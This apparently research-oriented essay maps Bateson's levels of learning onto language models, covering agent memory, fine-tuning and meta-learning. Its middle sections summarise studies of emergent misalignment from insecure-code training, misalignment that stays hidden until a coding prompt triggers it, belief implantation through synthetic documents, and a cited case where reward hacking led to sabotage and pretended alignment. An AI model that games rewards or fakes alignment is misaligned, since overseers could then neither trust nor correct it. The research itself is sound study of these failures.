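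A better first guess can still be Learning II, since narrowing the range of possible answers revises the set of alternatives. But the experimenter has to rule out answers carried over from earlier tasks. A calculation can illustrate a case without such carryover. Suppose a program draws five marbles from each of a series of bags. Either each bag holds marbles of a single colour, equally likely to be black or white, or each bag holds an even mixture of the two. The program initially gives the single-colour possibility a probability of 0.1, but each bag does in fact hold a single colour.

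In each bag, the last four marbles match the first. The probability of this is 1 if each bag holds a single colour and 1/16 if bags are mixed, so each bag multiplies the odds of single-colour bags by 16. If p is the resulting probability of single-colour bags, then after one marble from a new bag, the program calculates the probability that the next will match as p + (1 − p)/2.

| Bags seen before | Probability that bags have one colour | Probability that the second marble in a new bag matches the first |
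|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The program learns far more about the third bag from one marble than it did about the first bag. The colours of the earlier bags don't help it predict the colour of a new one, which is as likely to be black as white, so the gain comes only from what the program has learned about bags in general. One could still call all of this zero learning, as with the program that worked out what X meant.

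By the same logic, a test of a language model needs tasks whose answers don't help with later tasks, and it should compare performance after the same number of examples in each task. It also needs a control prompt of the same length filled with unrelated tasks, in case the model does better after any long prompt.

### Reversals within a prompt

A reversal series meets the first of these conditions. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task that comes close to Bateson's test. A model chooses between two options over 20 blocks of n trials. Within a block, one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rewards swap without notice when the next block begins. The easy version sets n to 2 and the hard version sets it to 4.

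With n = 2, a player who switches after every loss wins half the time, however long the game lasts, while a player who has noticed the pattern can switch before the loss and win nearly every time. Li and colleagues tested 16 models and found marked limitations in this ability in particular. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The task is harder to pass than Bateson's test, because a player who switches after a single loss already relearns as fast as the feedback allows. Its error count stays flat at one per reversal, and one would expect a flat count from the frozen bandit networks too. The player can do better only by anticipating the reversal, so a poor score doesn't show that a model would fail to speed up on tasks where relearning takes many trials.

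*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tests something closer to that, using several stimuli whose correct responses all change together. A learner who grasps this can use an error on one stimulus to correct its responses to the others, including those it hasn't seen since the change. In the sessions that showed such inference, both people and language models recovered after one error, while in the others they improved gradually. But the researchers sorted the sessions by accuracy on the trial just after the first error, which guarantees part of this contrast. The share of sessions in which a model recovers after one error would be more informative.

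Repeating a task does not always help. In one experiment from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompt presented a task three times before the question. Each presentation contained a random walk of 500 steps through a five-by-five grid of tokens, followed by three examples of a rule. The model performed poorly even though the grid and its tokens were the same each time. Treating the repeats as more examples of one task should have been enough, since the model did not have to generalise to a new grid.

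### An agent that keeps its past attempts

Newer experiments often study agents, which are language models that act through software, for instance by running commands and reading the results. The code that builds the model's prompts and carries out its actions is called the harness. The harness can add records of earlier attempts to the prompt for the next task, so experience accumulates in the prompt while the model stays frozen.

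Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were bug reports for one code library, file-handling jobs in a set of simulated apps, measurements in a text-based laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before any experience of that task entered the prompt, so more examples of the same task could not explain a gain.

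With a frozen model and no memory, the average success rate was 28.8 per cent. The best of four methods of keeping past attempts raised it to 49.4 per cent. This method kept one successful attempt per task, with the feedback, until the space for old attempts ran out. The success rate rose from 15.6 to 53.2 per cent in the laboratory but only from 28.5 to 32.7 per cent on the database.

Much of this gain seems to come from remembering facts. In the simulated apps, the agent soon almost stopped looking up the instructions for calling each app, because they appeared in its earlier attempts. These instructions stay the same across tasks, so reusing them is closer to Learning I, with the app as the repeated situation. But the agent also came to approach new problems differently. On the database, it increasingly submitted a query without testing one first, and both its successes and its wrong submissions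 rose.

The agent treated a new problem as one that needed no investigation, like Bateson's dog that waits when it should be trying things out. This looks like Learning II, and it partly hinders the agent. When the researchers added weight updates that rewarded successful attempts, the agent checked its work more often, and its average success rate rose slightly, to 51.6 per cent.

### One cycle of attempt, note and reuse

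Old attempts take up room in the prompt, so many systems have the model write notes instead. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested several of these systems on series of related problems. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with deliberately obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of them that it saves. One of the systems gives the model a notepad, which the harness inserts in the next prompt. A cycle might go like this (the price format is the benchmark's, while the question and the note are made up for illustration):

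1. **Attempt.** The agent has to find the average price of an electronics product. It spends several queries locating the right table and column, and computes an average of about 2,000 dollars.
2. **Feedback.** The answer is wrong. A further look shows whole numbers such as 1999 in this table but prices such as 19.99 in the others.
3. **Written rule.** The model adds a line to its notepad: "Electronics prices are in cents, so divide by 100."
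4. **Reuse.** The harness puts the notepad in the prompt for a later question about electronics, and the model writes the correct query without exploring.

Halfway through the series, the tables get new names and some columns change format. The agent then has to detect that some of its notes are out of date.

To separate learning from general skill, Asawa and colleagues ran each system a second time without memory on the same problems and computed

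gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (highest possible reward − average reward without)

Gain here is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so one that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has gained 25 per cent. Across the benchmark's six kinds of problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent when it kept its whole history in the prompt and 18.2 per cent with the notepad. ACE, which keeps a "playbook" and revises it after every problem, gained 8.6 per cent and cost more per run than any other system. Notes therefore helped, but they lost something that the full history kept. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents hold on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback contradicted them.

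### Notes that record answers and notes that change the approach

Under Bateson's definitions, notes can belong to different levels. The notes below are also made up and could all come from the database series. Their levels are inferred from his definitions.

| Note | Where it helps | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer to question 7 was 412." | Only if question 7 comes back | Learning I |
| "Electronics prices are in cents." | Later questions about those prices, until the format changes | Learning I |
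| "Look at a few rows of a table before writing a query on it." | Any unfamiliar table | Learning II |
| "If a query that used to work fails, recheck every note about that table." | Any database that can change | Learning II |

The note about cents is harder to classify. It makes later questions quicker to answer, which produces the kind of curve that Bateson took as a sign of Learning II, but it does this by supplying part of the answer. If some syllables in Hull's experiment had reappeared in later lists, people would have learned those lists faster too, and Hull could not have attributed the gain to practice at memorising.

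The change in the database helps to tell the two apart. Afterwards, a note about cents may be false, but the advice to look at a few rows is still good. This is only one reversal, and a full reversal test would require an experimenter to change the database repeatedly. If the agent needed fewer queries to recover each time, its notes would have to include something about change itself.

Engineers sometimes aim for Learning II from the start. *From Context to Skills* (2026) has models build a skill file, a short text placed before a model's standing instructions, without weight updates or outside feedback. A general instruction in such a file looks like Learning II, but we can't tell from its wording whether it changes how the model learns.

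*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tests a written rule of this kind. A frozen model read a user's past choices, wrote a short profile of that user, and used the profile to predict new choices, such as product ratings. The profile holds what the system has learned about one person, which is Learning I. The model wrote every profile from the same instruction, which a program repeatedly revised according to how well the profiles worked across a group of users. If the revised instruction also worked better for new users, that would be Learning II in written form.

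It did not carry over to 200 new users, for whom the revised instruction did no better than the original, which the researchers had written by hand. It also did no better than an instruction revised on scrambled data, in which each profile came from the wrong person's history. Scrambling had made no detectable difference to the score that guided the revisions, so the process could refine the wording but could not reward better adaptation to individuals. On the rating task, putting some of the user's own past ratings in the prompt worked clearly better than any profile. The revision process chose among candidates using only 30 users, and the study covers one model, so it doesn't rule out written Learning II elsewhere. The same scrambled-data control would be worth running on any skill file credited with teaching a model how to learn.

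Whatever the level of a note, the lasting change is in a text file, not in the weights or the activations. When a session ends, the program can discard the activations, and the weights have not changed. A person can read, correct or delete the file, and deleting it returns the agent to where it started. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an update to either the model's weights or the lasting state of the harness as learning by an agent, so its definition covers this case.

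However, the file works only with a model whose training lets it follow written advice and a harness that puts the right page in the prompt at the right time. For the frozen model alone, the notes are just more input. If anything here reaches Learning II, it is the model, harness and file together, which form the kind of circuit that Bateson described as having mental characteristics.

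## Fine-tuning that changes facts, habits or character

Fine-tuning puts new information into a model's weights, where no one can find and delete it as they could a line in an agent's notes. Developers use it to teach a model about a company's products, for example, or to give it a certain tone of voice. The update rule always works to lower the loss on the chosen examples, but the results can vary widely. The model may pick up a fact or a habit, start to learn differently from later data, or change its conduct on subjects that the examples never mentioned.

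### Facts and habits

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents can implant invented facts, and that this works best when the documents agree with one another and clearly reinforce the invention. This kind of fine-tuning is Learning I by the same standard as training on a single task. What the model learns can be narrow. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a failure called the reversal curse, which is unrelated to the reversal test.

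Habits learned in fine-tuning can spread much further. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on general prompts unrelated to maths.

This change doesn't seem to be Learning II, because nothing suggests that the model now learns anything faster, slower or differently. One could argue that it is, since the model draws its words from a different vocabulary and so from a different set of alternatives. But a response that spreads to many situations is still a response, so neither the breadth nor the size of a change determines its level.

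### Learning which source to trust

Fine-tuning can also change what later fine-tuning teaches. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this with Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Implicit meta-learning is learning to learn without an outer loop designed for it. An earlier version was titled *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, where "context" means the prompt.

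The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random strings, or aliases. The training data contained two kinds of text:

- Questions with answers, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen".
- Definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz stands for Cleopatra.

Each definition starts with a tag, and the two main tags were random strings of six characters. Answers about an alias always fitted the person in its definition when the tag was the reliable one, and never did when it was the unreliable one. The model had no other way to tell the tags apart. Definitions and questions were separate training items, so the model never had an alias's definition in its prompt when it answered a question about that alias.

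Training had two stages, with different people in each.

| Stage | Definition | Questions in training | Share of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag, true | Yes | 25% |
| 1 | Unreliable tag, false | Yes | 25% |
| 1 | None | Yes, using the alias | 10% |
| 1 | None | Yes, using the real name | 10% |
| 2 | Reliable tag, true | No | 8% |
| 2 | Unreliable tag, true | No | 8% |
| 2 | New tag, true | No | 8% |
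| Neither | None | No | 6% |

In the first stage, the model went through the data 20 times. It trained on five of the six questions about each person, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing. The model did better on the test questions when it had a reliable definition than when it had none. It did slightly worse with false definitions than with none, so it had learned some of those too.

In the second stage, the model went through a set of definitions ten times, with no other training material. All the definitions were true, whatever their tag, and this stage did not reward the model for trusting one tag more than another. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about each new person. It answered better about people whose definitions had the reliable tag than about those whose definitions had the unreliable tag.

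The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people. The model's training loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so it had memorised both groups equally well but made more use of the definitions with one tag when answering questions. Some answers, such as a person's gender, are easy to guess, but guessing should help equally with both tags.

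The model learns at both levels in the first stage. It learns who xyz is, which is Learning I, and it learns what the tags indicate, which is Learning II because it changes how the model learns from later definitions. Bateson suggested that all Learning II might consist of changes in how a learner divides experience into contexts and uses context markers. The tag is a context marker because it indicates what sort of statement follows. Both levels of learning take place in the weights here, whereas in the bandit networks Learning II took place in the weights and Learning I in the activations.

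Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare their result with MAML. Like MAML, their first training stage produced weights that change how the model generalises from later updates, but it used ordinary training without second derivatives.

The experiments also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right for 95 per cent of the people, the model followed the tag more than the evidence about a particular person. Asked who an alias stood for, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition with the reliable tag than a true one with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definition.

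### Trust, distrust or vocabulary

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this. When they trained on both stages at once, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The comparison between the two familiar tags still shows that the first stage changed later learning, but it doesn't show that the first stage made the model a better learner than it would have been without it. By Bateson's definition, the change can be Learning II whether or not it made the model a better learner.

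A sceptic might say that the model had only learned two words. If the reliable tag came to mean "is" and the unreliable tag "is not", then the second stage taught the model that one alias is Darwin and another is not Curie, which would be Learning I throughout. In a later summary of the work, Krasheninnikov replies that this would explain how the model uses the tags in a prompt, but not why learning their meanings would change how it updates its weights.

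The researchers also tested the idea by running the second stage alone with "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when questions asked for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country. So replacing the tags with words that already had meanings reproduced only part of the effect.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a related account in which the model infers from its training data how reliable each source is, then uses information from the reliable ones. Some of this learning is still at Bateson's second level, because the model applies its judgement of a source to every later statement from it.

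One hypothesis about how the effect works inside the network is that the model stores which tag an alias had and suppresses the untrusted definitions when it answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the tag from the model's activations, but it failed in the standard set-up, which counts against this hypothesis.

The other hypothesis concerns the gradients. An update on a definition helps with questions about the alias only if it pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as an update on those questions would. After the first stage, this agreement was greater for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on either. That would explain why the same amount of training on a definition affects the answers more when the tag is reliable. It is still unclear why ordinary training produces this agreement.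 Larger batches, which average over more examples before each update, weakened the effect, as one theory of gradient descent predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything else.

The effect doesn't depend on pretraining. It appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers, and also in an image network. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, so their results don't show whether the effect matters for ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* found that it made little difference whether the documents attributed the invented facts to well-known institutions, plausible fictional ones or nobody, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. However, these models had no first stage in which some sources proved wrong, so the study doesn't rule out that a model can learn to distrust a source.

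### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The third effect of fine-tuning became widely known in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by expressing anti-human views. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behavior goes against what its developers and users want, and they call the spread of bad behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment.

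*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared.

A common way to measure the effect is to ask a fine-tuned model eight harmless questions and have another language model grade the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the model answered each question 50 times, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled answers.

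Many replications have used other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Tan and colleagues got some emergent misalignment even from harmless data, by training a model to profess odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to profess popular tastes did not have this effect.

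Emergent misalignment can depend on the type of training data and on how long training lasts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause it, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned after 40 steps, but kept the coding skill without the broad change if training stopped at step 8. A model can therefore learn the narrow skill before the broad change appears.

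### What character words describe

Learning to write insecure code is Learning I. The spread to other subjects is harder to place. The Spanish example shows that breadth alone doesn't make a change Learning II, but Bateson's account of character gives a better reason to consider that level.

Bateson thought that words such as "fatalistic", "dependent" and "bold" describe possible results of Learning II. A proper definition of such a word would describe the pattern of Learning I that could produce the trait. His fatalist behaves as someone might after a long time as the subject of a Pavlovian experiment, where events happen whatever the subject does. He added that these words don't strictly describe a person in isolation. Dependence, for example, is a pattern in the interaction between people.

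The security-course experiment fits this account well. The code is nearly the same in both versions, so a list of the model's responses would hardly distinguish them, but the relation between request and response differs. Giving a trusting user code with a hidden flaw harms that user, while giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it helps. If "malicious" describes a pattern between two parties, training on the first exchange could make a model malicious and training on the second should not.

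Bateson's point that two sets of alternatives can share a member also applies. Both a malicious assistant and an obliging assistant helping a teacher would write insecure code. A reader can't tell from the code alone which set it came from, but may be able to tell from the request.

A made-up calculation shows how much the request could matter. Suppose a learner thinks the speaker in its training examples is either malicious or helpful, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious speaker is five times as likely as a helpful one to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. Each example of this then multiplies the odds of malice by 5. If the request asks for insecure code, both speakers are equally likely to provide it, so the odds don't change.

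| Insecure answers so far | Chance of malice, ordinary requests | Chance of malice, requests for a security course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 0.1% |

Gradient descent doesn't explicitly calculate these odds, and researchers disagree about why the narrow lesson spreads. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some attribute the spread to a misaligned persona already latent in the model, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions an argument by Soligo and colleagues that fits the last explanation, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

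### Inoculation prompting

If the request determines what a response teaches, a trainer should be able to change the lesson by editing the request. Tan and colleagues do this with a method they call inoculation prompting. They add a short instruction to every training example, asking for the trait they don't want the model to learn, and then test the fine-tuned model without the instruction.

For the maths answers in capitalised Spanish, the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered new prompts in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without inoculation used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time, but one trained with the Spanish instruction on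 the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one about odd tastes. This substantially reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

The meaning of the instruction mattered. On the insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The exact words could matter too, since prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that only mentioned being evil.

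Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. The arithmetic of the loss supports this. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of p, an update pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.999 to 0.1, about a tenth. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

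A two-stage experiment by the same researchers closely resembles implicit meta-learning. They first fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals, with one of these sentences added to every example. "You are Bob." reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice." reduced the learning of capitals, but less strongly.

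Before the first stage, "You are Bob." had nothing to do with Spanish. The first stage made it a context marker, and the marker then changed what the model learned in the second stage. This is good evidence for Learning II, because the first stage changed how the model learned later, not just its answers.

Wichers and colleagues, who developed inoculation independently in a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that elicit more of the unwanted trait before training leave less of it afterwards. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in setups that cause emergent misalignment, such instructions often fail to elicit the trait, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. Refusals would limit inoculation because an instruction that the model refuses to follow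 should do little to make bad answers less surprising.

### How hard it is to undo

Bateson thought that Learning II was "almost ineradicable", especially when people acquire it in infancy. Part of his reason was that habits save effort by letting people act without re-examining their assumptions each time, so people rarely correct those assumptions.

Bateson also thought that learners' behaviour helps create the situations they expect. In psychotherapy, for example, a patient who expects the therapist to act like a parent behaves in ways that invite the therapist to do so. Similarly, a person who believes in magic doesn't give up the belief when one spell fails.

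Emergent misalignment seems much easier to remove. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concludes that light fine-tuning can easily mitigate this kind of misalignment, though not necessarily others. *An Emergent Mirage* describes misaligning a model, realigning it and then trying to misalign it again. Only 40 examples of good answers caused a large drop in misalignment. Some of the later results depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers corrected for this, the model still realigned quickly, and they could misalign it again. They suspect that both changes are brittle and superficial.

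That sequence is close to a reversal series, though too short to show whether the model gets faster at switching.

But some of the misalignment may remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt began with a coding instruction like the one in the insecure code data, the model sometimes gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Other ordinary training data gave consistent results.

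In Bateson's terms, the coding instruction had become a context marker. The later training corrected the model's conduct in ordinary conversation but did not include the situation in which the model had learned to behave badly. It therefore did not change what the model expected in that situation, much as nothing corrects the dog that twitches before every meal.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompts, like later harmless training, can hide emergent misalignment from general tests, though prompts that resemble the training data still bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction about code security brought back broad misalignment in their own models. Inoculation may therefore do more to teach the model when to show a trait than to stop it learning the trait.

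This kind of fine-tuning seems to lack the self-fulfilling pattern Bateson describes. The trainer supplies the correct answers whatever the model would have written, so a hostile model gets the same examples as a friendly one. A patient's behaviour, by contrast, influences how the therapist responds.

Reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's own answers, comes closer to Bateson's case. A model that never tries an honest answer never receives a reward for one, so its expectations could go uncorrected. The effects of training also spread broadly in reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring, and this led to sabotage and pretended alignment. It would be worth testing whether such changes are harder to undo than those from training on supplied answers.

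### Characters from pretraining

Fine-tuning may select a character that the model already had, rather than create a new one as the discussion above assumes. *R²A* (2026) summarises this view, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). Pretraining on text by and about many kinds of people lets a model simulate many characters, and later training and the conversation together determine which one appears. Developers normally try to make it a helpful assistant.

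Several findings support the view that later training mostly strengthens or weakens characters the model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits formed early in pretraining. Adding these directions to the activations still changed the model's behaviour after all its later training. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those related to being an assistant. Strengthening single features in an ordinary model produced up to 62 per cent misaligned answers, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought its behaviour almost back to normal.

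These experiments show that such directions can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning depends on them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides better evidence on that point. Four unrelated kinds of training data shared a small group of directions that were present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added them to a model that had never been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent.

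*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that explanations of this sort rely on complicated manipulations of internal representations that researchers define subjectively. This is a fair concern about labels such as "evil" or "toxic persona", since a direction that affects many kinds of bad answer need not correspond to anything like a character. But whatever the directions represent, they existed before fine-tuning, and in the removal experiment the broad change did not occur without them.

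If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the selection looks like Learning I, because the set of characters stays the same and errors on the training data change which one the model shows by default. Learning II would have happened earlier, in pretraining, when the model learned which kinds of answer belong together. This would also explain why realignment can take so few examples, since the helpful assistant character is still available and doesn't have to be learned again.

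The conclusion changes if we treat the model's individual answers as the alternatives. A character is then a set of likely answers, and a new default character means that the model chooses from a different set, which is Learning II on Bateson's wording. He did not require the set to be new to the learner. Inoculation suggests that the selected character can also affect what the model learns next, because an instruction that brings out a trait during training changes what the model learns from that training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes more generally that the spread of a learned behaviour depends on how the character active during training relates to the default one.

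A direct test would train a misaligned model and its original version on the same new examples, with no added instruction, and compare what each learned beyond those examples. If they learned different things, the change of character would be Learning II, even if the character came from pretraining. Without such a result, the clearest case of Learning II in fine-tuning is the modest one with the tags, where the researchers measured later learning directly.

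## Changes to the training procedure

The fine-tuning experiments changed what a model learned, and sometimes how it learned later, but not the rule that updated its weights. Developers also change that rule, its settings and the choice of data, and programs have begun to make some of these changes. Such changes might seem to be Learning III. If pretraining teaches a model to learn from its prompt, then pretraining is Learning II, and changing pretraining changes the process of Learning II.

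Placing changes to the training procedure at Learning III is an inference from Bateson's definitions. In the nearest published assignment, von Goldammer and Paul put a machine that changes its own algorithm at Learning II. Both answers can be right, since the level depends on what the training was doing before anyone changed it. When a network trains on one task, training is Learning I and improving the update rule is Learning II, as with the one-weight network and its adjustable learning rate. When training teaches a network how to learn, improving the update rule is Learning III. However, Bateson wanted more from Learning III than a third layer of change.

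### What Bateson asked of Learning III

Bateson classed replacing one deep assumption with another as Learning II, and only a growing ease in making such replacements as Learning III. He listed six changes he was willing to call Learning III. The right-hand column below gives a possible counterpart in a network for each change, inferred from his wording.

| Change on Bateson's list | Possible counterpart in a network |
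|---|---|
| Forming the habits of Learning II more readily | Needing fewer tasks to pick up what a new family of tasks has in common |
| Closing the loopholes that let one avoid Learning III | Testing an expectation even while it keeps paying off |
| Learning to change habits acquired by Learning II | Learning how to drop an expectation about a family of tasks |
| Learning that one forms such habits without noticing | Representing the effects of past training and correcting for them |
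| Limiting or directing one's Learning II | Selecting which data may change how one learns |
| Learning the contexts of the contexts of Learning I | Learning what determines which family of tasks comes next |

Bateson noticed a contradiction in the list, because a learner that understands its own Learning II may form more habits or fewer. Either way, he expected it to be less bound by its habits.

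Bateson also thought that learners reach this level only under pressure from contradictions among their own assumptions. A therapist can create this pressure by opposing a patient's assumptions, getting the patient to act against them, showing that they conflict, or having the patient exaggerate them in a dream or under hypnosis. The patient can usually escape the pressure. For example, someone who is rewarded only now and then learns that a failure doesn't mean the response was wrong, so the habit survives a run of failures.

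To get past this loophole, the learner would have to ask why rewards come so irregularly. Bateson's examples are a pig rooting for acorns, a gambler at a slot machine and a man looking for his car key. In Learning II, the learner treats these as one kind of situation, in which persistence is rewarded. Anyone who asks how each situation came about will stop treating them alike, since the slot machine has an owner who set the odds. Bateson asked the same question about the laboratory, where the sequence of events an animal meets depends on how psychologists design research, how they deal with one another and where the money comes from. For a language model, the corresponding influences are the decisions of the company that trains it.

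Bateson regarded a person's self as the sum of the habits that Learning II produces, so when Learning III loosens those habits, the self takes on "a sort of irrelevance". Some people then reach a great simplicity, in which hunger leads directly to eating, and others feel their identity merge into the relationships around them.

### A reversal test one level up

An experimenter can test the formal part of this account by counting outer-loop steps. In MAML, the outer loop learns a starting weight from which new tasks are quick to learn. Suppose the targets in a family of tasks all lie near +1 for a while, then near −1, and keep alternating, and that each outer-loop step closes a fifth of the gap between the starting weight and its best value. After every change, the outer loop takes fourteen steps to bring the starting weight within 0.1 of its new best value, even after the hundredth change.

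The arithmetic is the same as for the single weight with a flipping target, except that an expectation about tasks now flips instead of an answer. Each expectation replaces the one before, so this is Learning II without Learning III. If a third rule enlarged the outer loop's steps whenever a large error returned after a settled period, the count could fall from fourteen to nine, then six, then five, which would be Learning III in the formal sense.

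One could run this test on the bandit networks by training them on linked arms, then on independent arms, then on linked arms again, and counting how many tasks each retraining takes.

### When an engineer changes a setting

Suppose an engineer sees the loss jumping about, halves the learning rate and restarts the run with fresh weights. No network has learned anything about training, because none has gone through the change. Even if the engineer resumes from saved weights, the network learns at a different speed because of something done to it, as the tired rat did.

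An engineer who tries three learning rates and keeps the best is correcting a choice within a fixed set, so the engineer's learning is perhaps only at Bateson's second-lowest level, Learning I. An engineer who needs fewer trial runs with each new model shows Learning II. Both are examples of the engineer's learning, so they don't establish the level of the network's learning.

The best candidate for Learning III here is the circuit formed by the engineer and the network. Errors reach the training procedure in this circuit because the engineer reads the loss and acts on it. Whether this is Learning III depends on how the change affects Learning II. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a different mixture of data made a network take answers from its prompt instead of storing them in its weights. An engineer who switches from one mixture to the other replaces one product of Learning II with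 another, and switching back may take just as long.

If the estimate by Muşat and colleagues holds, halving the input's length should make induction heads appear in about a quarter of the time. An engineer who does this after noticing that the heads are slow to appear would be speeding up a piece of Learning II in response to an error, so the circuit would meet the formal definition of Learning III.

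### Three nested loops

A program can change the training procedure in place of engineers. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a small system with three loops, each of which shapes the learning in the loop below it. In every trial, a network receives two signals in turn, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. A task sets the correct answer for each of the four possible pairs of signals, so there are sixteen possible tasks. In the hardest one, the network must answer 1 if the two signals match. Miconi kept this task and its reverse, in which the network must answer 1 if the signals differ, out of the training, which left fourteen.

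1. **Episode loop.** This loop covers one trial. The network holds the first signal in its activations until the second arrives, answers, and then receives its error.
2. **Task loop.** This loop covers 400 trials of a single task. After each trial, the network changes its own connections.
3. **Evolutionary loop.** This loop covers 1,000 generations. In each generation, a program makes 500 mutated copies of a network with 70 units, gives each copy a randomly chosen task, and scores it on the last 100 of its 400 trials. It then shifts the original network towards the mutations that did well.

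Each connection has an innate weight W and a number Π that sets how far experience can change it. Both stay fixed for life and change only through evolution. A third number, P, starts at 0 at birth and changes after every trial:

working weight = W + Π × P

new P = old P + 0.03 × R × H

R is the negative of the error. H is a fading record of small random disturbances to the receiving unit, each multiplied by the signal that was arriving through the connection. A large error therefore pushes the connection away from the disturbances that preceded it, and over many trials the disturbances that led to smaller errors have the most lasting effect on the connection. Miconi wrote this rule by hand, and evolution never altered it.

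Before evolution, the networks learned very little in their 400 trials. After 1,000 generations, or about 200 million trials, they could learn the matching task within one lifetime, although none of their ancestors had trained on it.

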